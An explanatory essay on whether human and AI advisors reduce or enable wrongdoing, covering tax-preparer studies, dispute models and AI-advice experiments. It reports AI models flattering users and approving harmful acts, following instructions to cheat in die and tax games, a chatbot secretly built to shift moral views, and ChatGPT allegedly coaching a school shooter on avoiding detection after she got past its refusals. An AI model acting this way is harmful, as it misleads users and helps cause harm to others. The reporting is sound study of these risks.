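Over 85 million American taxpayers, or 57%, used a paid preparer in fiscal year 2024, according to *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), a report by GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress. This is partly delegation, because the preparer fills in the return. But the client decides what to tell the preparer and signs it, and many clients presumably ask what they can get away with.

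Two early studies used audits from 1982, as DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2019) describe in *Seeking Professional Advice*. Steven Klepper and Daniel Nagin (1989) and Klepper, Mazur and Nagin (1991), in *Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance*, found that tax preparers improved compliance on items with clear reporting rules. Klepper and Nagin also found that preparers made compliance worse where the law was ambiguous. The business share of a car's mileage, for example, is much easier to dispute than wages that an employer has already reported.

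Later audits show a similar pattern. DeBacker and colleagues looked at returns for 2006 to 2013. Among people with capital gains, such as profits from selling shares, auditors corrected the figure on 23% of the returns that a paid preparer had completed and 35% of the others. But paid preparers' clients had understated their gains by an average of $8,051, compared with $3,167 for the others. Preparers may therefore prevent careless mistakes while encouraging clients to take larger risks. However, their clients had higher incomes, which accounts for some of the difference in dollars.

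People choose whether to hire a tax preparer, so a simple comparison could be misleading in either direction. Would-be evaders may be more likely to seek expert help, or anxious and honest people may be. Brian Erard (1993) tried to correct for this using audits from 1979. He estimated that accountants and lawyers increased noncompliance roughly 4.5-fold, and that other preparers increased it by about 15%. His method required strong mathematical assumptions about how people choose a preparer.

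In *Seeking Professional Help*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2024) used about 135,000 random audits and concluded that paid preparers increase underreporting by roughly 3,900 dollars per return. The paper's 2019 draft explains the method and gives a figure of about 3,100 dollars. People are more likely to hire a preparer if many of their neighbors do, so the researchers predicted each person's choice from the share of people in the same ZIP code who used one. They then checked whether people with a higher predicted chance of hiring a preparer had underreported more income. A simple comparison that didn't account for who chooses to hire a preparer gave only about 1,400 dollars, which suggests that more honest people are more likely to hire one.

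The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. When DeBacker and colleagues used other local characteristics to predict who would hire a preparer, their estimates ranged from $1,301 to $5,594. The method also assumes that neighborhoods where many people use preparers don't differ in other ways that affect tax evasion.

One of their findings casts some doubt on that. Using the same method, they estimate that people who used preparers earned about 12% less in wages, and more from self-employment, than others with the same total income. DeBacker and colleagues suggest that preparers help clients turn wages into business income, which is easier to hide. But neighborhoods with many preparers might have more self-employed people, who can hide income with or without help. The researchers did not control for sources of income, because preparers may influence them, so they cannot easily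 rule this out.

DeBacker and colleagues found that people whose tax returns were prepared by volunteers complied about as well as people who did their own taxes. This may be because volunteers don't need to win customers with large refunds. But their clients also have fewer chances to cheat, since the volunteers mostly help people on low incomes and don't handle some kinds of business income.

Other evidence suggests clients pay for aggressive advice. Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Tax Preparers in Individual Tax Optimization*, followed Americans who switched tax preparers between 2011 and 2020. Their taxes fell when they moved to a preparer who was better at cutting tax bills, and rose by a similar amount when they moved to a worse one. The most effective preparers charged the highest fees, and the tax agency selected their clients for audit more often. Some preparers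 may have encouraged evasion, but people already evading tax may also have sought them out.

Human advisors probably reduce wrongdoing in some cases and assist it in others. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Tax Professionals*, matched the records of 2.5 million Italian taxpayers to audit files. They found that people evaded more tax if their tax professional's other clients did, partly because evaders chose tolerant professionals and partly because information spread through the professional. A firm with thousands of clients can learn from their audits what inspectors look for, which no client could work out alone.

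### Incompetence and enforcement

Some of the damage that preparers do has nothing to do with clever advice. In most American states, anyone can prepare tax returns for money. GAO staff made 19 undercover visits to preparers in 2014, and most of the preparers calculated the wrong refund. The errors ranged from 52 dollars too little to 3,718 dollars too much. For the 2025 filing season, a nonprofit group sent testers who posed as typical low-income customers to preparers in six states. Preparers without credentials often inflated deductions and misapplied credits, according to WICPA's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows* (2026). (WICPA represents accountants with credentials, who compete with such preparers.)

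Better qualifications would presumably reduce these blunders, but Erard's results give reason to doubt that they would reduce evasion. An expert knows more about both what the law requires and how far a client can stretch it.

Tax preparers can also make people more honest by passing on news about enforcement. In *Heard it through the Grapevine*, Boning, Guyton and colleagues report an experiment in which American tax officers visited firms in person. The visited firms then paid much more tax, and so did other firms that used the same preparers. In the model's terms, the preparers seem to have raised their other clients' estimates of the penalty.

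Preparers also respond to warnings about their own work. *Increasing voluntary tax compliance for return preparers* (Office of Evaluation Sciences, 2025) reports a trial in which a US government research team sent letters to a random selection of preparers whose clients' claims for tax credits looked doubtful. In the main group of 4,445 preparers, the letters reduced the share of returns with likely errors by 2.1 percentage points, from 31.9%. The dollars at stake fell by about 12%, partly because the preparers handled about 6% fewer returns. If the missing clients went to equally careless preparers, the real improvement was smaller. In another group of 2,725 preparers, the letters had no clear effect. *Increasing Voluntary Tax Compliance Through Outreach to Clients of Return Preparers*, also from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, reports that a companion trial reduced likely errors by writing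 to the clients instead.

A warning letter costs very little, so even a small effect is worthwhile. But most of the likely errors remained, and the usual penalties may be too weak to change that. A preparer who understates a client's tax by taking an unreasonable position on a return filed in 2026 faces a penalty of 1,000 dollars or half the fee, whichever is greater. In *Equilibrium Enforcement and Compliance in the Presence of Tax Practitioners*, Reinganum and Wilde showed mathematically that when such penalties are low and preparers save people a lot of effort, the tax agency can prefer that people do their own returns, even though preparers are more efficient.

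### When both sides have an advisor

Tax evasion harms everyone else who pays tax, and no one represents them when the evader consults an advisor. In a dispute, each side can hire an advisor, but this can leave both worse off, even though it seems fairer.

Suppose a town and its employees' union disagree about wages, with 100,000 dollars at stake, and an arbitrator has to choose one side's offer. Without lawyers, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A side that hires a lawyer while the other doesn't raises its chance to 70%. If a lawyer costs 10,000 dollars, hiring one is worth the fee, because it adds 20,000 dollars to that side's expected winnings. Once the town has a lawyer, the union's chance falls to 30%, and hiring its own lawyer brings it back to 50%, which is also worth the fee. When both sides have lawyers, each has the same chance as before and is 10,000 dollars poorer.

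Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found this pattern in New Jersey wage disputes. Each side had a strong incentive to hire a lawyer, and over the years nearly all of them did. Agreeing to do without lawyers would have saved both sides money, apparently without changing the outcomes. In the system's early years, lawyers may have done some good by moderating their clients' biased views of the dispute, which is roughly what one would want from an advisor to an angry person, but this benefit didn't last.

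The money these towns and unions wasted was a fairly minor harm. In a war, two well-advised opponents can do much worse.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both.

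Fearon then asked why countries fight anyway. They may disagree about who would win. If A wrongly believes that its chance is 90%, it will demand at least 80, while B will offer at most 70. Better information would prevent this war, but A has little reason to believe B when it says its army is strong, because a weak country would say the same to get a better deal. An outside advisor would help only if both sides trusted it and it could check what they said.

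A country may also be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose everyone knows that A is growing stronger and will have a 90% chance of winning a war next year. A could then demand at least 80, leaving B with at most 20. B may prefer to fight now for an expected 30 if that would settle the matter for good. Both sides already have all the facts, so more information would not help. They need someone who can hold A to the deal.

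Fearon also considered disputes over things that are hard to divide, such as a holy site. He thought these were a less important cause of war, because countries can usually offer each other something else in compensation. An advisor could help by pointing out such a trade.

The same problems arise in smaller conflicts. A gang may overestimate its strength, and good information could correct that error. It may also attack a rival now because it expects the rival to be stronger next year, and an advisor who confirms that expectation could make the attack more likely.

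### Training people to settle disputes in Liberia

After Liberia's civil wars, many people had conflicting claims to land, and the courts were too weak to settle most of them. Christopher Blattman, Alexandra Hartman and Robert Blair tested whether outsiders could help in *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (2014). A lottery selected 86 of 246 towns for training in negotiating and mediating disputes without going to court. About 15% of the adults in these towns received it.

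A year later, the selected towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence than the others. People who had not attended the training benefited too. After three years, residents still reported far fewer violent disputes.

This is encouraging for the argument about advice, because the training gave people a less harmful way to pursue their existing claims without giving anyone more land. But besides informing individuals, the program promoted shared norms for settling disputes, and a town that expects people to honor settlements can help with the problem of broken promises that Fearon describes. One person who sought advice alone, while the neighbor handled disputes as before, might have gained much less.

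The training also had some bad effects. The selected towns had more extrajudicial punishment, in which people punish suspected offenders without a court, so people who learn to enforce the rules themselves can evidently use that ability to do harm. There were also some signs of more nonviolent disagreements, although that may be good if people had previously been afraid to raise them.

### When advice lowers harm

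In the model, telling people the true penalty cannot tempt anyone into a harmful act if that penalty outweighs the gain. For hidden cash sales and tenants' deposits, the penalty often doesn't outweigh the gain, so the effect depends on who asks. The young men in Lochner's survey thought their risk of arrest for car theft was several times higher than it was. If other potential offenders are like them, an advisor who only quotes the odds will meet more people who overestimate the risk, like the florist, than people like the barber. Many of those who overestimate it will stay honest out of conscience, but an advisor who wants to reduce harm should offer more than the odds.

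An alternative prevents a harmful act only if it is worth more to the client than the act. Once the barber knew the true risk, the loan had to be worth more than 1,000 dollars to him. If the accountant had also taught him how to hide sales safely, the loan would have needed to be worth more than 3,250 dollars. A client may therefore still choose the harmful act if an advisor offers a better alternative but also helps with the act.

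Advisors' incentives also matter. Paid preparers compete for clients who want a low tax bill, and they often face only a modest penalty if they lower it improperly. Even a scrupulous preparer may prevent little evasion if clients can easily switch to someone less scrupulous, as the Italian evaders seem to have done. An advisor's refusal prevents more harm when most other advisors would also refuse, or when it would be hard for the client to find one who wouldn't.

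Clear rules make it harder for an advisor to help a client cheat. A tax preparer who knows that the tax agency already has a record of someone's wages can only tell the client to report them. Where the rules are vague, the same preparer can honestly say that an aggressive claim might succeed, and a client who wants to hear this may not ask how likely success is.

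## What experiments with AI advisors have found

A chatbot may tell people what they hope to hear, as a tax preparer might to keep clients. Researchers have tested how people respond to such advice and to franker advice. Most measured what people said they would do or how they behaved in games for small sums. None of the experiments described here counted crimes, arrests or assaults.

Nearly all of these experiments also gave people advice whether or not they would have asked for it. The experiments can therefore show whether people follow an AI's advice, but not whether an angry or tempted person would ask for it before acting.

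### Following advice and being changed by it

Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 people in Britain talk for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. They didn't seem to be more careful when more was at stake, since over 60% said they had followed advice that an automatic grader rated as high-stakes.

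But 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which means many people will say this whatever the subject. The advice also had no noticeable benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups no longer differed.

People can truthfully say they followed advice that changed nothing. Suppose 100 people have each quarreled with a friend. Sixty already mean to apologize and 40 don't, and an advisor tells each of them that their plan sounds right. If they all do as they planned, all 100 have followed the advice, but only the 60 who already meant to apologize do so. People may also misremember what they did, or give the answer they think the researchers want. To find out whether advice made a difference, researchers have to compare what people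 do with and without it.

Maier, Wong and colleagues made that comparison in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026). They entered people in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before answering, some people discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisors, so the comparison of donations is based on about 423 people.

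| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Another participant | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| How trustworthy people found the advisor (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | |
| Words the advisor wrote per conversation | 525 | 65 | |
| Conversations in which the advisor approved of the person's plan | 87% | 47% | |
| Average donation the advisor suggested, if any | £36.70 | £35.90 | |

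People thought much more highly of the AI's advice than of the human advice, and said it had changed their minds slightly more. The differences in donations were small enough to be chance. If anything, people who talked to the AI gave less than people who got no advice. The results are compatible with a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest loss of generosity. Maier and colleagues also cite Babin and Chauhan's (2026) experiment with economic games, in which people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it than after AI advice.

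The model seems to have adapted to the people it was advising. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it usually suggested giving far less, about as much as the human advisors did. A company that only asked its model what it would do could therefore be badly misled about the advice it gives.

The human advisors were weak competition. They were strangers in an online study who wrote very little, and only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. So the high ratings don't show that people would prefer a chatbot to a good friend or an accountant.

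In another experiment, AI advice did change what people did. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, recruited 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, who could appeal their property tax. All of them got access to a website with personalized information, filing instructions and evidence to support an appeal. Half also got an AI chatbot, and 78% of these started a conversation with it. The chatbot raised the share of households that filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. (Some of them might otherwise have hired an agent, so the total number of appeals may have risen by less.)

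Every household had the same information, so the chatbot apparently helped people judge what to do with it. This supports the third premise, that people miss good options because they lack information or judgment, like the shop owner who has never heard of paying tax in instalments. But these households stood to save money by following the advice, whereas the people in the lottery had to decide how much to give up for strangers. The increase was also smaller among less-advantaged households, who may need such help most.

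### Agreeable advisors and quarrels

An advisor can influence how people treat each other even if it suggests nothing new, by telling them that they are in the right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often this happens. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages:

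- 3,027 general requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the community had decided that they had
- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document

On average, the models approved of what users had done or planned 49% more often than humans did. This appears to mean percentage points, because the human approval rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design. The models approved in 51% of the cases that Reddit users had condemned and in 47% of the cases involving harmful or dishonest behavior.

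Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

After the approving replies, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined conflicts and 10% lower, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, in the real ones. Participants also wrote practice letters to the other person, and 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. The experiments measured only intentions and practice letters,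 and nobody checked whether participants made up with the other person afterward.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no group without advice, so they can't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologize than they would have been on their own, or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues considered adding neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. The results still partly support the argument about advice. People apparently can be led to apologize more by a chatbot that can disagree with them than by one that can't, and the approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

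However, people preferred the approving replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. This gives a company a reason to make its chatbot agreeable, much as taxpayers' wish for a low bill gives tax preparers a reason to be aggressive. The effect did not depend on whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply.

Maier and colleagues object that the human judgments came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. If so, the 49% figure reflects Reddit's norms as well as the chatbots' behavior. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit has its own norms, but report similar results with paid online workers as the human baseline. Maier and colleagues' own data also undercut much of the objection. When they used nearly the same grading instructions on ordinary participants, the AI still approved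 far more often than the humans (87% versus 47%). The objection also doesn't affect the three experiments, which didn't compare chatbots with Reddit users.

But approving of someone's plan to give £30 to charity is fairly harmless, so we can't conclude from those figures that ChatGPT-5.5 would approve of forging a signature. Most of the models Cheng and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may be less sycophantic, as Anthropic's figures on relationship guidance suggest.

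A chatbot can also make an upset person more upset. In a 119-person pilot for *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations and changed its instructions to stop this. In the main study, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI every day for five days. Their sense that the AI was competent, useful and close to them changed mainly because they kept using it, and less because it knew personal details about them. A person who consults a chatbot about every argument with a partner may therefore come to trust it more, whether or not its advice is good.

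### Handing over moral judgments

Experiments with volunteers can't show how often, in ordinary life, people let a chatbot decide what is right. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, let the AI make their moral judgments, or let it make personal decisions for them. The lead researchers work at Anthropic, and they used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

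Severe cases of each of the three risks occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Handing over moral judgment counts as severe when a user does it systematically, for example by saying that they trust only the AI's ethical guidance. Moderate cases include regularly asking the AI whether one is a good person. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate level of one of the three risks.

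In some of these conversations, Claude called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side, and told the user what to do about the relationship. Other users asked it to write personal messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few came back to say they regretted it, and that the message hadn't sounded like them.

In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. If people outside the lab retaliate as readily as the players in Staněk and colleagues' money-burning experiment, an AI that confirms an imaginary attack may give someone a reason to strike back. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many users later hurt anyone.

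Most of these figures measure the potential for harm. Clear signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, and the researchers found no such signs for moral judgments. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that showed these risks, which fits Cheng and colleagues' findings on flattery.

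The results also provide little evidence about what happens when someone who already wants to hurt an enemy asks for advice. Before classifying the conversations, the researchers removed those in which users showed malicious intent, reasoning that an AI shouldn't help such people pursue their goals anyway.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether a chatbot can also change people's moral views. Fifty-three young people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

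The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average among the 26 people in this comparison rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other four acts barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one was trying to persuade them.

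The size of these changes is uncertain because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time anyway. The acts in the control condition wouldn't be expected to show this drift, since their average rating was already close to the middle. Teng and colleagues report that additional checks excluded this explanation, but the study had so few participants that it would be good to see the result replicated in a larger one.

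The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer was also inconsistent, and wanting to punish someone is closer to expressive harm than giving an abstract moral rating. The experiment therefore shows what someone could do with a chatbot built to persuade, but it is much weaker evidence of how an ordinary advisor affects its users. People also don't accept every moral argument from an AI. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

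The same power can correct a false grievance. In an earlier study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, cited by Teng and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4 lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. If a man wants to kill a politician because of a conspiracy theory he has read, such a conversation may do more good than any advice about better means, though he would have to be willing to have it.

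### Advice to cheat and advice to be honest

Some experiments have tested advice about cheating directly. The best known, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-J, a small open-source model that is long outdated. In the experiment, 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the number. Each point was worth 50 pence, but the researchers paid only a randomly chosen tenth of the participants. Some participants first read a short text, written by GPT-J or another person, that encouraged them either to be honest or to report a higher number.

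If everyone had been honest, the average report would have been about 3.5. People who read no advice averaged 3.99, so some of them were already lying. Those who read GPT-J's advice to cheat averaged 4.60, while those who read its advice to be honest averaged 4.01, about the same as with no advice. Human-written advice had very similar effects. Telling people which texts came from an AI made no difference.

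Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, analyzed the original data again and got the same results. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but they didn't repeat the experiment. The advice to cheat raised the average claim by only about 30 pence, which was worth about 3 pence to a reader with a one-in-ten chance of payment.

One explanation for the lopsided result is that the advice to cheat worked as an excuse. People who read it thought exaggerating was more common and more acceptable than people who read the advice to be honest thought it was. People learned nothing new from the advice to be honest, because they already knew what it means to report a die roll truthfully.

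Other people can also treat advice as an excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let participants pay to punish strangers who had behaved selfishly. Participants punished less if the stranger had received advice to be selfish, and more if the stranger had ignored advice to be generous. They held strangers more responsible for following advice from an AI than from a human, but didn't punish them more. If friends and colleagues react the same way, a chatbot that approves of selfish behavior may also weaken the disapproval that would otherwise discourage it.

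Advice to be careful was more effective in an experiment on taxes. In *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors*, Swider asked a representative sample of American taxpayers to decide how to fill in a return where the law was ambiguous. An accountant or an AI recommended either the position that would save more tax or a more cautious one, and a control group got no advice. Each of the AI's recommendations shifted people's decisions toward the position it recommended, so those who read the cautious one reported more conservatively than the control group.

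The results may differ because the die-rollers knew the honest answer and the taxpayers didn't. If so, an AI could reduce wrongdoing by people who are unsure what the rules require, such as the executive Ben Horowitz, who asked his lawyer about backdating stock options. It would have less effect on people who know the rules and are looking for a reason to break them. This is a guess from two quite different experiments, but it fits the evidence that human tax preparers improve compliance where the rules are clear.

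Swider also found that people relied more on advice that lowered their tax than on advice that raised it. An advisor who gives equal amounts of cautious and aggressive advice could therefore still make tax returns more aggressive. People relied more on accountants than on the AI, partly because they thought accountants knew more about tax and partly because they expected accountants to be more committed to keeping their taxes low.

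### Letting a machine do the cheating

In all of these experiments, people got advice and then acted themselves. Someone who delegates a task to an AI doesn't have to do the dishonest part themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether this makes cheating easier.

In the first experiment, 597 people earned one cent per point for ten die rolls. Some reported the numbers themselves, and the others had a machine report them. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine.

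| How people reported their die rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar figures among those who delegated. With the dial, nobody has to write down that a two should become a six. Köbis and colleagues think this vagueness lets people profit from a lie without feeling that they ordered it. Some people may not have realized that turning the dial toward profit meant lying, although the result held when the researchers changed the labels.

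Most people now give instructions to an AI in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't clearly ask the machine to cheat more than the human. In a similar experiment about taxes, participants asked the machine to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they asked the human to declare.

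The bigger difference was in how often agents followed instructions to cheat as much as possible. Across the two tasks, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) followed about 95% in the die game and about 60% in the tax game, where cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross.

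Delegating to AI could therefore increase fraud even if nobody becomes less honest, because it removes the people who would have refused. A shop owner who wants to falsify the books may currently have to find a bookkeeper willing to do it.

The four models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Köbis and colleagues also got the models to refuse more, most effectively by adding a sentence to the user's instructions that explicitly prohibited misreporting in that task. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well. But a company can't write a separate prohibition in advance for every fraud its customers might think of.

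### A chatbot that nobody asked

The closest thing to a measure of real offending comes from a scripted chatbot much simpler than ChatGPT. From March 2022, people who searched the British version of Pornhub for terms linked to child sexual abuse saw a warning that such images are illegal. Many also saw the chatbot, called reThink, which offered to put them in touch with Stop It Now, a confidential helpline.

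Joel Scanlan and colleagues at the University of Tasmania evaluated the project in 2024 and found that these searches declined over about a year and a half. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and some people may have continued searching on another site. The chatbot always appeared with a warning, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. The site displayed millions of warnings, which led to fewer than 500 visits to the helpline's website, so most of the people who stopped searching probably did so because of the warning, not because they had talked to anyone.

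Even so, the project avoided the main weakness of the fourth premise, that people must ask for advice in time. The warning appeared without anyone asking for it, just as someone was about to look for illegal images. A chatbot that waits for a question can't warn a man who is about to throw a punch, or an executive who sees nothing to ask about.

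## The expected effect of AI advisors used by everyone

If everyone consulted an AI before acting, some people would do less harm and others would do more. To estimate the overall effect, one can work out the change for each kind of harm and add up the results:

R = the sum, over all kinds of harm, of H × c × (p − u)

- *R* is the total reduction in harm. If it is negative, harm rises.
- *H* is how much harm of that kind people would do without AI advisors.
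- *c* is the share of wrongdoers who consult an AI beforehand.
- *p* is the share of those people's harm that the advice prevents. Advice that they ignore, or that only confirms what they already meant to do, doesn't count.
- *u* is uplift: the harm that the AI's help adds, as a share of the same people's harm. It includes harm by people who would otherwise have done none, such as the florist who started hiding sales once she knew the true risk.

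The table applies the formula to an imaginary country. All inputs are assumptions, chosen only to show how the calculation works. Harm is in billions of dollars a year.

| Kind of harm | H | c | p | u | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shootings in arguments | 100 | 2% | 10% | 1% | 0.18 |
| Tax evasion | 50 | 30% | 10% | 5% | 0.75 |
| Online fraud | 40 | 50% | 1% | 4% | −0.60 |
| Total | 190 | | | | 0.33 |

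In this example, AI advisors prevent 330 million dollars of harm, which is less than 0.2% of the total. Shootings do the most harm but account for little of the reduction, because few people in a quarrel stop to ask for advice. Tax evaders have months to ask for it, and some would willingly pay their taxes in instalments. Fraudsters also use the advisors, but mostly to get help committing fraud.

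Small changes in the assumptions can turn a net reduction in harm into a net increase. If uplift for fraudsters is 6% instead of 4%, total harm rises by 70 million dollars. Total harm also rises if uplift for tax evaders is 8% instead of 5%, or if 80% of fraudsters, instead of 50%, use AI. Wider use can't turn a good effect into a bad one for any single kind of harm, but it can give more weight in the total to the kinds that AI makes worse.

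Advice can prevent only a limited amount of harm because p can't exceed 100%, but u can. If AI lets the fraudsters who use it do twice as much harm (u = 100%), fraud rises by $19.8 billion. Even if advice stopped every would-be shooter and tax evader who asked for it, and gave none of them any uplift, it would prevent only $17 billion of harm.

### What AI adds to crime

The best recent evidence on uplift comes from hacking. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the agency found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. But their AI agents work faster than human hackers, search more thoroughly, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security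 can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

Even though the attacks aren't novel, they can raise u, which measures how much harm people do. If a gang that used to break into ten companies a month now breaks into twenty in the same way, and does as much damage in each, its uplift is 100%. If attacks require less skill and patience, people who previously lacked either may also start carrying them out.

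These attackers are delegating work to AI, and advice alone would probably help them less. However, many people who have an AI advisor can also ask it to carry out the task, so a forecast of what happens when everyone has one should include both advice and delegation.

The size of the uplift can also change within weeks. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were fixing weaknesses. On December 1, a week after publishing its account of familiar weaknesses, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading models had changed the risk for all organizations.

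There is less reason to expect that AI will persuade hackers to stop. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judged AI unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The report covers how attackers use AI, not attempts to dissuade them from attacking, so it is only indirect evidence that p is low.

Sophos (2026) reports that AI is making online scams much cheaper to produce and more convincing across languages. Fraudsters can now try to deceive people whose language they don't speak. Sophos sells protection against such scams and may be inclined to stress the danger, but the claim is plausible because chatbots translate well. None of these reports measures how much extra harm AI has caused, so the 4% in the table could easily be too low.

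### People who discussed violence with a chatbot

Some people talk to a chatbot for months before they commit violence. The best-documented case is the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home, then six people at a school, and then herself.

She had exchanged more than 28,000 messages with ChatGPT since August 2023, according to 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis. In at least 39 conversations she imagined mass shootings. ChatGPT tried to stop or dissuade her in more than 2,000 messages, and repeatedly suggested she seek help from a doctor, emergency services or other outside sources. But she also got past its refusals, according to the Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026).

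Survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. Their complaint quotes the chat logs and alleges that ChatGPT gave the shooter advice about weapons, encouraged her fantasies and coached her on avoiding detection, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). The court has not yet decided the case. The two accounts can both be true, because a chatbot can advise a user against harm in one conversation and help the same user cause it in the next.

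In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged her account, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police. Some investigators thought she might be planning real violence. Managers and lawyers decided not to report her, partly because they thought the messages were fantasy and partly to protect users' privacy. The company closed the account, but two days later she was using another one she already had.

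After the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" at the time. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for reporting users, because someone may be about to commit violence without telling a chatbot the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the attacker. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April for not alerting the police.

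OpenAI will also let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and may pause the accounts of people who have several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). The company made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it gave no earlier figure for comparison. Without one, and without knowing what the police found, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is catching more dangerous people or reporting more harmless ones. The company plans to publish a safety report in 2027, which may help.

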